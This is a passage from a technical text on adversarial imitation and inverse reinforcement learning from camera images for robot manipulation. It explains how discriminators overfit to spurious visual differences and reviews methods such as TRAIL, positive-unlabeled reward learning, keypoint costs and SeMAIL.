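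These differences are consistent across demonstrations, but the starting positions of objects vary from episode to episode. If the layouts are random for both the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, no general rule about them separates the two. A large network can still memorise which particular layouts belong to the demonstrations.

People also behave differently from robots. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, two of which used human demonstrations. The people sometimes paused to think about their next move and decided for themselves when they had finished, whereas the learner's episodes always ran for 200 steps. With the human demonstrations, discriminators needed more regularisation than with demonstrations from a trained program on the same tasks, and smaller networks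 worked better. Orsini and colleagues take this to mean that human quirks are easier to overfit. The discriminators received joint angles and similar readings rather than images.

Robot policies that copy actions directly from images have a related weakness. They rely on incidental factors such as camera viewpoint, background and lighting, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that this happens when the parts of a pooled dataset differ much more in irrelevant features than in relevant ones. Demonstrations and robot samples increasingly fit this description during training, because the robot's motions become more like the teacher's while the difference in lighting stays the same.

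### What one telltale pixel does to the loss

How much can such a difference lower the guided-cost loss? Take $N$ demonstrations and $N$ robot samples, and suppose that every importance weight is 1. Put the demonstrations into the second sum as well, as Finn and colleagues had to with small batches. With $D$ for the demonstrations, $S$ for the samples and $\bar c_D$ for the mean cost of the demonstrations, the loss is

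$$\mathcal{L} = \bar c_D + \log\left[\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{\tau\in D} e^{-c(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau\in S} e^{-c(\tau)}\right)\right]$$

The sum over the samples is never negative, so dropping it can only make the expression smaller. What remains inside the logarithm is half the mean of $e^{-c}$ over the demonstrations. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of an exponential is at least the exponential of the mean, so

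$$\mathcal{L} \;\ge\; \bar c_D + \log\tfrac12 + \log e^{-\bar c_D} \;=\; \log\tfrac12 \;\approx\; -0.693$$

A flat cost gives a loss of 0, so training has 0.693 to gain in total. (Other importance weights shift the floor by the mean logarithm of the demonstrations' weights, but there is still a floor.)

Now suppose that one pixel near the edge of the picture is bright in every demonstration, because of the teacher's sleeve, and dark in every robot sample. Let the cost depend on that pixel alone, with a total of $-k$ for each demonstration and $+k$ for each sample:

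$$\mathcal{L}(k) = -k + \log\frac{e^{k}+e^{-k}}{2} = \log\frac{1+e^{-2k}}{2}$$

| $k$ | Loss | Gradient on other features, relative to $k=0$ | Loss without demonstrations in the second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.566 | 0.24 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.675 | 0.036 | −4 |
| 3 | −0.691 | 0.005 | −6 |

A trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, so in a pour of 100 steps the network needs an average of only 0.03 per frame to reach $k = 3$.

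The third column follows from the gradient. Consider a feature that matters, such as the number of spilled almonds, whose weight is still zero. The gradient on that weight is the feature's mean over the demonstrations minus its mean over all trajectories in the second sum, weighted in proportion to $e^{-c}$. Once the pixel has given the demonstrations a low cost, they dominate the second mean, so the two means nearly cancel. This leaves the difference between the demonstration and sample means, multiplied by $1/(1+e^{2k})$. That factor falls from a half at the start to about 0.0025 at $k=3$, which makes the gradient towards penalising spills about 200 times weaker. An optimiser that rescales its steps can make up for a small gradient, but learning to penalise spills would barely reduce the loss, which at $k=3$ is already within 0.0025 of its floor.

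If the second sum leaves out the demonstrations, the loss is $-2k$, which has no lower bound. This is the divergence that occurred in the 2016 experiments.

A cost based on spills could approach the same floor, as long as the robot's pours are bad. But the robot could then lower its cost by spilling less, whereas the pixel cost assigns the same value, $+k$, to all its motions.

### Why a hundred demonstrations are easy to separate

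The telltale pixel is a made-up example, and the network doesn't need one to separate demonstrations from robot episodes. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Requiring it to output $+1$ for the first frames of 100 demonstrations and $-1$ for the first frames of 100 robot episodes gives 200 linear equations in 12,289 unknowns (the weights and the threshold).

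Such a system has a solution whenever the frames are in general position, here meaning that no frame is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to one. Camera noise practically ensures this for real photographs. The condition fails if the same image appears in both groups, as it could in a simulator that always starts from the same state. The solution exists however the frames are labeled, so a linear rule could separate the 200 frames without error even if they had been assigned to the two groups by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training frames is therefore no evidence of a real difference between the groups, let alone one that concerns the task.

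Networks also easily find real differences between sets of images. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to recognise which of several large image collections a picture came from. Four of the five architectures they tried were right more than 80% of the time, and even very small networks did well. The collections came from the web and were meant to be general, so they are harder to tell apart than images of a laboratory bench with and without a person at it.

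Recording more frames of each episode sounds like a cheap way to make memorising harder. It helps less than one would expect, because the frames of one episode share their lighting, camera angle and object layout. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. With $E$ episodes of $F$ frames each, and a share $\rho$ of some feature's variance lying between episodes, the number of independent observations is effectively

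$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{EF}{1+(F-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.9$, the 20,000 frames in a hundred 200-frame episodes contain about as much information as 111 independent frames. Doubling the number of episodes raises that figure to 222, but doubling the frame rate leaves it at 111. For a block that nobody touches, $\rho$ is 1 and each episode counts as one independent frame, however long it lasts. Extra frames add information about things that change during an episode, such as the gripper's position, but a network that memorises episodes by their fixed contents doesn't use that information.

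### Discriminators that memorised the table

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found discriminators that separated demonstrations from robot samples without learning the task. They used two simulated robot arms and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by having a person steer the arm with a 3D mouse. The robot scored a point for every step at which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode. The researchers used these points only to evaluate the imitators, whose reward came from a discriminator. Its output was near 1 for demonstrations and near 0 for the robot (the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention). Its input images were 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers per camera.

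In their explanation, the discriminator can use two kinds of feature. Some are relevant to the task, and others are spurious, meaning that they separate the demonstrations from the robot's samples but have nothing to do with the task. Early in training the robot moves erratically, so either kind works. As the robot improves, its frames resemble the demonstrations in every respect relevant to the task, so the relevant features become less predictive and the discriminator has to rely on the spurious ones. The reward then stops carrying information about the task, and the robot gets worse again.

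Żołna and colleagues tested this with a simple task, lifting a red cube, which every method they tried did satisfactorily. When they added a blue and a green block to the table, behavioural cloning did about as well as before, but every version of the standard adversarial method did worse, although the extra blocks had no role in the task and the robot looked the same in both sets of images. The discriminators reached perfect accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the discriminators had memorised the initial block positions of all 100 demonstrations.

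A control experiment supports that conclusion. During training, the researchers started each robot episode from a block layout taken from one of the demonstrations, so that the layout no longer revealed whether an episode came from the robot or a demonstration. The standard method then did much better, even in evaluations that still used new layouts. The researchers also recorded 25 more demonstrations that they did not use in training. The standard discriminator's output rose towards 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, which means that it classified correct human demonstrations as robot episodes.

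In another experiment, the researchers changed the shade of the demonstrator's gripper to imitate the scratches and wear that a real robot accumulates after the demonstrations. The standard method again did worse, despite random changes to the images' brightness and contrast during training. Testing on held-out demonstrations reveals when a network has memorised the blocks, but it would not have revealed reliance on the gripper's shade, or on a teacher's hand, because held-out demonstrations share those features.

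Żołna and colleagues tested a reward that only distinguishes demonstrations from robot samples. They replaced the discriminator with a fixed reward of 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every frame from the robot. On plain lifting, robots trained with this reward still collected about half as many points as those trained with the best discriminator. With the extra blocks, they averaged fewer than 5 points out of 200. The robots could learn even though the reward for their own behaviour was always 0, because the learning algorithm also trained on the stored demonstrations and could learn that states leading towards them are valuable. Moderate success on an easy task therefore doesn't prove that the reward contains any information about the robot's own attempts.

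### Making the discriminator forget

Ordinary regularisation is poorly suited to this problem. To reward lifting, the discriminator must be able to locate the red cube, and a network that can do that can also locate a blue one. Żołna and colleagues expect strong regularisation to make the problem worse when the spurious feature is simpler than the task, as a change of colour is. They also tried gradient reversal, a form of domain adaptation, but found that it did not adequately prevent the problem.

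The paper's own method, TRAIL, uses two sets of frames that contain no task behaviour, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot. Together they are called the constraining sets. In most experiments, they were the first ten frames of every episode, before the demonstrator or robot had done anything. If a discriminator can tell the two sets apart, it must be using a spurious feature.

1. Draw a batch of ordinary frames from both sides and compute $G$, the usual score for classifying them correctly, which the discriminator tries to make large.
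2. Draw a second batch from the constraining sets and measure the share that the discriminator classifies correctly.
3. If that share is a half or more, subtract the $G$ of the second batch from the objective. The gradient step then makes the discriminator worse at telling these frames apart. If the share is below a half, leave them out.
4. Update the policy with the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output.

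As a formula, the discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A) - \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\right]G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

where $s_E$ and $s_A$ are the ordinary frames from the expert and the robot, the hats mark frames from the constraining sets, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the discriminator gets 14 out of 20 early frames right, the step pushes it back towards guessing. At 9 out of 20 there is no push. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. A blue block or a dark gripper looks the same in the first frame as in the hundredth, so a network that can no longer use it at the start of an episode will probably lose it for the rest. That last step is an expectation about how networks generalise. In principle, a network could ignore the gripper's colour until the arm moves and use it from then on.

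TRAIL also uses actor early stopping, which addresses the problem that the robot's success sets off the failure. It ends a robot episode once the discriminator's output has stayed above its median for that episode for ten steps in a row. The robot's data then contain few completed lifts, so a lifted cube remains a good sign of a demonstration. Stopping after a fixed number of steps also worked when Żołna and colleagues tuned the number to the task, but the results were very sensitive to it. They gave early stopping to the standard method too, so that the two methods in the comparison below differed only in the constraining sets. The comparison shows the best average score in the first twelve hours of training, with and without data augmentation. Augmentation here means random changes to each image's brightness, contrast, saturation, cropping and rotation, plus some noise.

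| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Standard, with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | Standard, with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

On the plain lifting task, the constraining sets made little difference when augmentation was on. With the extra blocks, the score was high only when TRAIL and augmentation were combined. Augmentation was probably needed because 100 demonstrations contain few enough early frames for a network to memorise. Without augmentation, the network could treat those exact images as exceptions and still recognise the demonstrations in all other frames.

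TRAIL matched the demonstrators on four tasks that were at least as hard, including stacking and insertion, and outperformed them at lifting with the changed gripper. With both the changed gripper and the extra blocks, the standard method learned nothing useful, while TRAIL still learned to lift. Frames from a randomly moving robot worked about as well as early frames.

The method depends on someone supplying frames that are known to contain no task content, which is easy for lifting a cube. Żołna and colleagues varied the number of early frames per episode on two tasks. Between 1 and 20 worked well, and beyond 20 the scores gradually fell, presumably because the later frames included some of the task. They acknowledge that suitable frames may be hard or impossible to find if the spurious difference changes during the episode. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher's hand is on the arm from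 the first frame, so early frames would capture it, but they would miss a shadow that the teacher casts only when leaning in to tip the cup. All of these experiments were in simulation, where spurious differences between demonstrations and robot samples arise only by chance or because the experimenters added them.

### What later work found

Xu and Denil (2019) found the same failure in other experiments at DeepMind, described in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. In a simulated lifting task, their discriminator classified its training demonstrations as successes throughout, but it classified fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as successes as the robot learned. They attribute this to the standard method's labels, which mark every attempt by the robot as a negative example. Those labels are accurate at first but become wrong once the robot starts to succeed. After that, a successful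 attempt differs from a demonstration only in incidental details such as lighting.

Xu and Denil therefore treat the robot's attempts as unlabelled, a mixture in which an assumed share $\eta$ are successes. They estimate how well the discriminator recognises failures from two quantities that they can measure:

$$\text{loss on failures} \;\propto\; R_0(\text{robot}) - \eta\,R_0(\text{demonstrations})$$

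Here $R_0$ is the average loss from labelling a set of frames "failure". A discriminator that perfectly separates the demonstrations from the robot's frames has almost no loss on the robot's frames and a very large loss on the demonstrations, so the estimate becomes negative. No real loss can be negative, so this is a sign of overfitting, and the method reverses the gradient step when the estimate falls too far. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.5, the method nearly matched the demonstrators at lifting, and it still beat the standard method when the distractor objects differed in shape between the demonstrations and the robot's environment. The correction limits how many of the robot's frames the discriminator can reject but does not determine which ones. Xu and Denil say that this depends on the network's tendencies.

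TRAIL's early-frame constraint does not help on every task. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) added it to a method that learns from stored recordings, with no new attempts by the robot. Compared with general regularisation alone, the constraint raised the score from 173 to 224 in a sliding task but lowered it from 232 to 178 in stacking a toy banana, where the unlabelled-mixture method raised it to 257. The demonstrations in this study were successful episodes picked from the same pool as the rest, so there was no consistent visual difference for the constraint to remove. On the banana task, a flat reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything else scored 208, more than the constrained reward, and true rewards scored only 300, so the final score there is a poor guide to the quality of the reward.

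In 2019, adversarial imitation from pixels was still an open problem for robot manipulation, but it now works on real arms, at least for short tasks. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to pick up and place an object from 64-by-64 images in under 40 minutes, starting from untrained networks. The robot succeeded in 82% of trials at its best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs. The reward network takes as input a compressed description of the image, which another network learns by predicting the outcomes of the robot's own actions. When the reward's training signal also shaped this description, the description collapsed in four of five runs.

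This is a large advance on the two-sentence footnote of 2016, but the conditions were favourable. People operated the robot to record the demonstrations, and even the video-only demonstrations showed the same robot, so the two sets of images did not differ by a teacher's hand or a different body. The learned behaviour could also get worse late in training. On a block-pushing task, success fell from 100% at the best checkpoint to 62% at the last, and an operator had to pick the best one afterwards.

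Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Pixels* that recent visual reward models still "tend to memorize specific pixel distributions" and fail outside their training conditions. They say this to motivate their own pixel-free method, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it matches the earlier experiments.

### An audit with early frames

The idea behind the constraining sets also gives a quick test that a team can run before training any cost. Computer vision researchers call it dataset classification. They train a network to guess which collection an image came from and use its accuracy to measure how much the collections differ. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications to driving scenes, licence plates and brain scans. For a robot, the collections are the demonstrations and the robot's own episodes, and the images should show nothing of the task.

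1. Take the first ten frames of, say, 100 demonstrations and 100 robot episodes.
2. Set aside 25 episodes from each side. Split by episode, because frames from one episode are nearly copies of each other, and a split by frame would reward memorising.
3. Train a classifier on the rest, with the architecture and augmentation planned for the cost network.
4. Let it make one guess for each held-out episode, by averaging its outputs over the ten frames, and count the correct guesses.

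Random guessing would get about 25 out of 50 correct, and would get 32 or more only about 3% of the time. Counting the 500 frames separately would make the result look more certain than it is, because two or three lucky episodes can produce 55% accuracy, which would seem convincing with 500 observations.

If the classifier beats chance, transforming the images can help show what information it uses. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a reference classifier identified which of three web collections an image came from 82.0% of the time. The study then transformed the images to keep only one kind of information, such as a depth map that keeps shapes and discards texture, and trained a new classifier on the result. Cropping is a simpler test. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified photographs from a face dataset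 far better than chance using only a 20-by-20-pixel corner that contained no face. If a classifier can identify the demonstrations from a corner of the robot's table, the cause is probably the lighting or the camera. If it can do so only from a crop around the gripper, the gripper should be checked. The fix is often physical, such as moving a lamp back to its original position or starting the robot's episodes from the same pose as the demonstrations.

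The discriminator's accuracy during ordinary training cannot replace this test. Low accuracy may mean only that the discriminator has not caught up with the policy. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment on motion data in which the policy was held fixed while the discriminator continued training. The discriminator soon separated the demonstrations from the policy's samples almost perfectly. Low accuracy also does not mean that the reward is useful. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built around a tabletop ball game, a discriminator's accuracy stayed at 55 to 60%, and the robot still played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which was sensible but not enough for the robot to play well. Its inputs were positions and speeds, so the problem did not come from using images.

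The audit would also miss the problem in TRAIL's main experiment. The extra blocks were placed at random in both the demonstrations and the robot samples. A classifier that had memorised the layouts of the training episodes would be guessing on new ones, so the audit would report no difference, even though the layouts ruined the reward. Testing on held-out demonstrations reveals this problem, so each test can detect a failure that the other misses.

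| What gives the demonstrations away | Early-frame classifier, on held-out episodes | Learned cost, on held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, gripper colour, lamp or camera angle | beats chance | low, so the cost looks sound |
| Memorised object layouts | at chance | higher than on the training demonstrations |
| Something that appears only mid-task, such as the teacher's shadow | at chance | low, so the cost looks sound |

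Neither test detects the shadow. To test for it, the team needs frames from the middle of an episode that show nothing of the task, which it can make by adapting the random policy from the 2019 experiments. The teacher moves the arm by hand for a few minutes without pouring anything, leaning in and out as usual, and the robot then repeats the same motions alone. If a classifier can tell the two recordings apart, a cost network can too.

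## Choosing what the cost network sees

A cost network can use a difference between demonstrations and robot samples only if that difference appears in its input. If the input leaves out the pixels that show the teacher's sleeve, the learned cost cannot depend on the sleeve. But a designer can also leave out too much. For example, a network that doesn't receive the cup's position cannot learn to use it to score a pour.

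### The pouring cost with four different inputs

Suppose a pour succeeds whenever the gripper ends up above the receiving cup. The cup can stand anywhere in the 28-by-13-centimetre rectangle of the 2016 experiment. Let $g$ be the gripper's final position, $x$ the cup's position, and $b$ the earlier hand detector, which is 1 when a human hand is in view. The demonstrator's stopping points scatter around the cup's centre with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

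In the maximum-entropy model, a quadratic cost corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution of positions, so fitting it only requires estimating a mean and a variance. A network that receives both $g$ and $x$ can learn the cost $\tfrac12|g-x|^2$, in square centimetres. If it receives only $g$, its cost has to depend on the distance from a fixed point instead. The best fixed point is the average of the demonstrated positions, which is the middle of the rectangle, and the variance along the long side is $28^2/12 \approx 65$ square centimetres. The learned cost is therefore about 65 times flatter in that direction, and its minimum is in the wrong place for most cups. If the cup's opening has a radius of 4 centimetres, a pour over the middle lands in the cup for $\pi\cdot 4^2/(28\cdot 13)$, or 14%, of cup positions.

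| Input to the cost | "Gripper over the cup" | "Hand in view" | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | cannot be expressed | cannot be expressed | pours over the middle, right for 14% of cup positions |
| $g$ and $x$ | can be expressed | cannot be expressed | pours into the cup |
| $g$ and $b$ | cannot be expressed | can be expressed | detects the hand, and at best pours over the middle |
| $g$, $x$ and $b$ | can be expressed | can be expressed | detects the hand first, and learns about the cup slowly if at all |

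A camera image contains everything in the last row and much more. The network in the first row is useless even though it has not overfitted. Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this failure, because the network gives new pours the same middling cost as the ones it trained on.

Using a small input also doesn't remove differences in behaviour between the person and the robot. The 2016 pouring cost had 26 inputs, including the gripper's velocities, so the network could have distinguished a person's slow push from the robot's faster motion without any image.

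### Points in the image

In the pouring task, Finn and colleagues gave the cost the target cup's position only through the feature points of the spatial autoencoder, which reduces each response map to a single point. To place that point, a softmax first turns the map into weights that add up to one. If $a_{ij}$ is the response at pixel $(i,j)$, its weight is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i'j'}e^{a_{i'j'}/\alpha}}$$

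where the network learns the temperature $\alpha$. The feature point is the average pixel position under those weights, $\big(\sum i\,s_{ij},\ \sum j\,s_{ij}\big)$. Besides the error of the rebuilt picture, training penalises sudden changes in the points' velocities. A pruning step then discards the points that do not respond reliably.

In a row of five pixels with responses 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and a temperature of 1, the third pixel gets 93% of the weight, and the average position is exactly 3. If a second object of the same kind appears at the fifth pixel, the responses become 0, 0, 4, 0, 4 and the average moves to about 4, where there is no object. Every map yields exactly one point, whether the picture contains no such object, one or several, which Finn and colleagues name as a drawback of the design. If the robot's cup looked like the target cup, a point meant for one of them could end up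 between the two.

The points record where things are and discard what they look like. This mostly keeps texture and colour out of the cost, but it also keeps out the level of almonds in the cup, and two points are too few to track fifteen almonds across a table. A change of lighting can still affect the cost, because the autoencoder uses some of its points to encode lighting and camera exposure so that it can reconstruct the image better. To prune such points, the robot films the goal scene for two seconds, or fifty frames, and drops every point that is not clearly present throughout. When the task was to scoop up a bag of rice, this left three of the sixteen points.

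In a test of pushing a Lego block, the controller using the pruned points left the block an average of 0.9 centimetres from its target. Without pruning the controller became unstable, and without the smoothness penalty the error was 5.1 centimetres, slightly worse than the 4.6 of a controller with no camera. An ordinary autoencoder with an equally narrow middle layer reconstructed the pictures more accurately, but its controllers were also unstable, so accurate reconstruction is a poor sign that a code is useful for controlling a robot. These tests used a fixed cost, the distance to the points in the goal pictures, so they measure how useful the points are for control but provide little evidence about learning a cost from them.

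The points follow whatever moves while the camera records. In the 2015 experiments, only the robot and the objects it moved were in motion, because the robot collected the images alone. The pouring autoencoder learned from the demonstrations, where a teacher's hand would have moved along with the arm. A point on that hand would be as harmful as the telltale pixel, but pruning against a goal scene without a person would probably remove it.

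Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, built the whole cost from four keypoints. Their simplest version has one weight for each coordinate of each point:

$$C_\psi = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big[\psi_k^x\sum_t(\hat z^x_{t,k}-z^x_{\text{goal},k})^2+\psi_k^y\sum_t(\hat z^y_{t,k}-z^y_{\text{goal},k})^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat z_{t,k}$ is the predicted position of keypoint $k$ at time $t$, and $z_{\text{goal},k}$ is its position at the end of the demonstration. The cost has eight adjustable weights. To set them, the program plans a motion under the current weights, predicts the resulting keypoint path with a learned model of the robot, and compares that path with the demonstrated one. It then differentiates through the planning step to find how to change the weights to bring the two paths closer. The method has no discriminator, so training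 never rewards the cost for distinguishing demonstrations from robot samples.

In the first experiment, a robot arm moved an object sideways. A cost learned from one demonstration did about as well on new targets as a cost learned from ten. The weights were small for a keypoint stuck to the background, as they should be. They were also small for every vertical coordinate, which may or may not be right. The demonstrations contain no evidence on whether the object's height matters, because it never moved vertically in them.

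The second experiment used a single video of a person putting a bottle on a shelf. Das and colleagues compared equal weights with three kinds of learned weights and measured the mean squared distance between the final keypoints and the goal.

| Form of the cost | Start near the person's starting point | Start closer to the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, nothing learned | 26.96 | 15.76 |
| One learned weight per coordinate | 40.99 | 3.61 |
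| Separate weights for every time step | 6.12 | 3.53 |
| Weights that vary smoothly over time | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The bottle has to move sideways first and then down. A cost with eight constant weights cannot represent that order, and from the farther start it did worse than no learning. So a cost can have the right inputs and still be too simple for the task. The evidence comes from one task with one demonstration, but it shows a real robot learning a cost from a video of a person, which the 2016 method could not do.

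### Features from a network trained on photographs

Keypoints have to be learned again for each scene. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) instead takes its features from Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and keeps the network's weights frozen. Inception's middle and upper layers produce 1,453,824 numbers for each frame, and the training set for each task was 11 to 19 phone videos of 30 to 50 frames each.

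To learn from so little, they drastically simplified the maximum-entropy model by assuming that every sequence of features is physically possible and that all features and time steps are independent. The partition function then has a closed form, so no robot samples are needed to estimate it. Learning proceeds in four steps.

1. Cut each video into a few stages, at the points that make the frames within a stage most alike.
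2. Score every feature by how well it marks a stage, and keep the best 32.
3. Fit a mean and a variance to each of the 32. The reward for the stage is high when the features are close to their means.
4. Add up the rewards of the stages, with each stage counting twice as much as the one before.

The score in step 2 is

$$z_i = 5\,|\mu_i^+-\mu_i^-| - (\sigma_i^+ + \sigma_i^-)$$

where $\mu_i^+$ and $\sigma_i^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$ over the frames of the stage, and $\mu_i^-$ and $\sigma_i^-$ are the same for all other frames. Suppose one feature responds to a tilted cup, with means of 0.8 and −0.8 and standard deviations of 0.6. It scores $5\times1.6-1.2=6.8$. A feature that responds to the demonstrator's hand, which is in view throughout, has the same mean in both groups, so its score is negative and the selection drops it. The comparison is between early and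 late frames of the same videos, and anything constant cancels. A shadow that falls on the table only during the tilt would score as well as the cup does.

With 32 features, the model fits only 64 numbers per stage, and a few hundred frames are enough to estimate them. On held-out pouring videos, the method classified stages well with 32 to 64 features, but its accuracy fell to 0% with 8,192 or more. This is probably because the model assumes that the features are independent. Thousands of features may respond to the same accidental detail in the training videos, and the model counts each of them as separate evidence.

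Yet selection was unnecessary. Sermanet and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear classifier on all 1.45 million numbers, and it did slightly better. With two stages per task, its output overlapped with human labels by 75.0% for opening a door and 69.2% for pouring. The 32 selected features gave 72.4% and 65.4%, and guessing gave a little over 30%. With so many weights, the classifier could have memorised the few hundred training frames, but its results on new videos show that it mostly had not. The number of inputs is therefore a poor measure of the risk of overfitting. The risk also depends on what the features make easy to express, and a network trained on photographs already responds to objects and their parts.

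The door reward also let a robot arm learn to open the door consistently over 11 rounds of ten attempts, starting from a motion that succeeded about 10% of the time. The arm learned about as fast as with a reward from a sensor in the door handle, even when every video showed a human hand. No robot learned to pour this way. In one pouring video, the reward stayed flat while liquid ran into the glass, and Sermanet and colleagues suspect that the liquid looked too much like the transparent glass. A reward built on the frozen features cannot respond to the liquid if those features do not capture it.

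The experiment by Sermanet and colleagues does not show that a frozen encoder solves the problem of spurious features, because they never trained their classifier to tell demonstrations from robot samples. A network trained on photographs probably responds to hands and sleeves as well as to cups, and a discriminator that reads its output could use those responses. Freezing the encoder only stops the discriminator from building new detectors. Sermanet and colleagues also did not train the same classifier on raw pixels, so the experiment does not measure how much the pretraining contributed.

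### Codes that rebuild the picture

A code can also be learned from images of the task itself, without deciding in advance what its numbers should represent. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, and Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the colours of the road and cars change over time. Each input to the policy has 28,224 numbers, and the demonstrations were eight games played by a trained program.

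On raw frames, the basic method scored some points at Catcher but zero at Enduro, the same as random play. Tucker and colleagues suspected that the discriminator overfitted because each update used only 1,024 steps of the learner's play. They tried keeping the learner's earlier games so that each update had far more samples. They also tried giving the discriminator a short code from an autoencoder instead of the images, which the policy still received.

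Ordinary autoencoders left the ball out of their reconstructions of old video games because such a small object adds little to the squared error. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, omitting a four-pixel ball that is 100 grey levels brighter than the background adds as much squared error as being 2.4 levels off at every other pixel. An autoencoder can therefore have a low error and still omit the one object that matters, whether that is a ball or a spilled almond. Tucker and colleagues replaced the usual error with a model in which each pixel belongs to one of a few classes of object, each with its own typical shade. This kept the ball sharp, but it relies on old video games having few colours, and a kitchen has many.

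The codes reduced overfitting. On Enduro, a discriminator trained on codes from 1,024 frames rejected fewer unseen expert frames than one trained on raw images from about sixteen times as many. But the policies did not improve by as much. Extra samples helped the policy more than codes did, and on Catcher the codes made no difference to the score. With the larger samples, policies trained with either kind of input scored some points at Enduro, but far fewer than the expert's 400. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but still ran into other traffic.

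Overfitting was evidently only part of the problem. The autoencoder was trained on random play, which rarely reaches the situations that matter later in a race, so its codes may have described those situations badly. Because it was trained to reconstruct the whole image, its codes also kept many details irrelevant to the score. A code of this kind would, for example, keep a teacher's hand, since the hand would take up more pixels than any almond.

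### Features that predict success

A network can keep the image information that helps predict future reward instead of learning to reconstruct the image. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023) trained their image features only through the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state and action. The discriminator and the policy use the same features but cannot change them, because the program blocks their gradients. The discriminator compares features from consecutive moments, so it doesn't need a record of the expert's actions.

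This arrangement prevents the discriminator from building a detector for the lamp. The critic also learns only from the robot's own recordings, in which the lamp never changes and the teacher's hand never appears, so representing either would not improve its predictions. Nothing actively removes them from the features, though, and the critic still predicts a reward that comes from the discriminator. If the robot can change something that the discriminator wrongly rewards, the features will come to represent it. Han and colleagues' real-robot system relied on a similar separation.

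Giammarino and colleagues compared their shared-feature method with PatchAIL, which runs adversarial imitation directly on pixels, one patch at a time. On 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated moving bodies, their method had the higher average score on nine and PatchAIL on four, mostly by small margins. The advantage in computing time was clearer. On the eleven tasks where both methods could be timed to 75% of the expert's score, the shared-feature method took between 15% and 90% as long as PatchAIL.

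The expert and the learner shared the same simulated scene, so their images had no incidental differences, such as a lamp or a sleeve, for the discriminator to exploit. The comparison therefore cannot show whether these features resist such differences. It does show that by 2023 a discriminator could learn from raw pixels when the two sets of images matched. This makes mismatched images a more likely cause of the 2016 failure than the number of pixels, but the inference is weak because the methods differ in many other ways.

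### Separating what the robot's actions change

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SeMAIL*, tested the mismatch directly. Their method learns a world model, a network that compresses images into a short state and predicts how that state will change, and splits it into two parts:

$$p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = p(z_t^+\mid z_{t-1}^+,a_{t-1})\;p(z_t^-\mid z_{t-1}^-)$$

The part $z^+$ changes with the robot's action $a$, while $z^-$ changes independently of the action, as passing traffic does. One decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from both parts. A second decoder is trained to reconstruct it from $z^-$ alone, which pushes as much information as possible into $z^-$. The discriminator and the policy receive only $z^+$.

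The experimenters placed simulated bodies against background videos of driving cars, using different videos for the expert and the learner. They compared SeMAIL with V-MAIL, an earlier method that does not split its world model. The scores below are the best each method reached during training, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert.

| Method | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin |
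|---|---|---|---|
| V-MAIL, one model | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| SeMAIL | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SeMAIL without the second decoder | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| SeMAIL with actions in both parts | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

In examples from Cheetah Run, V-MAIL's discriminator gave the learner's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's, while SeMAIL's gave it a probability near 0.5. A value near 0.5 would mean little without the scores, but SeMAIL's robot also ran about five times as well. The last row supports the explanation. When the background part also received the actions, the two parts swapped roles in the reconstructions, and the discriminator received the scenery. The second decoder helped a great deal on Cheetah Run but more than halved the score on Walker.

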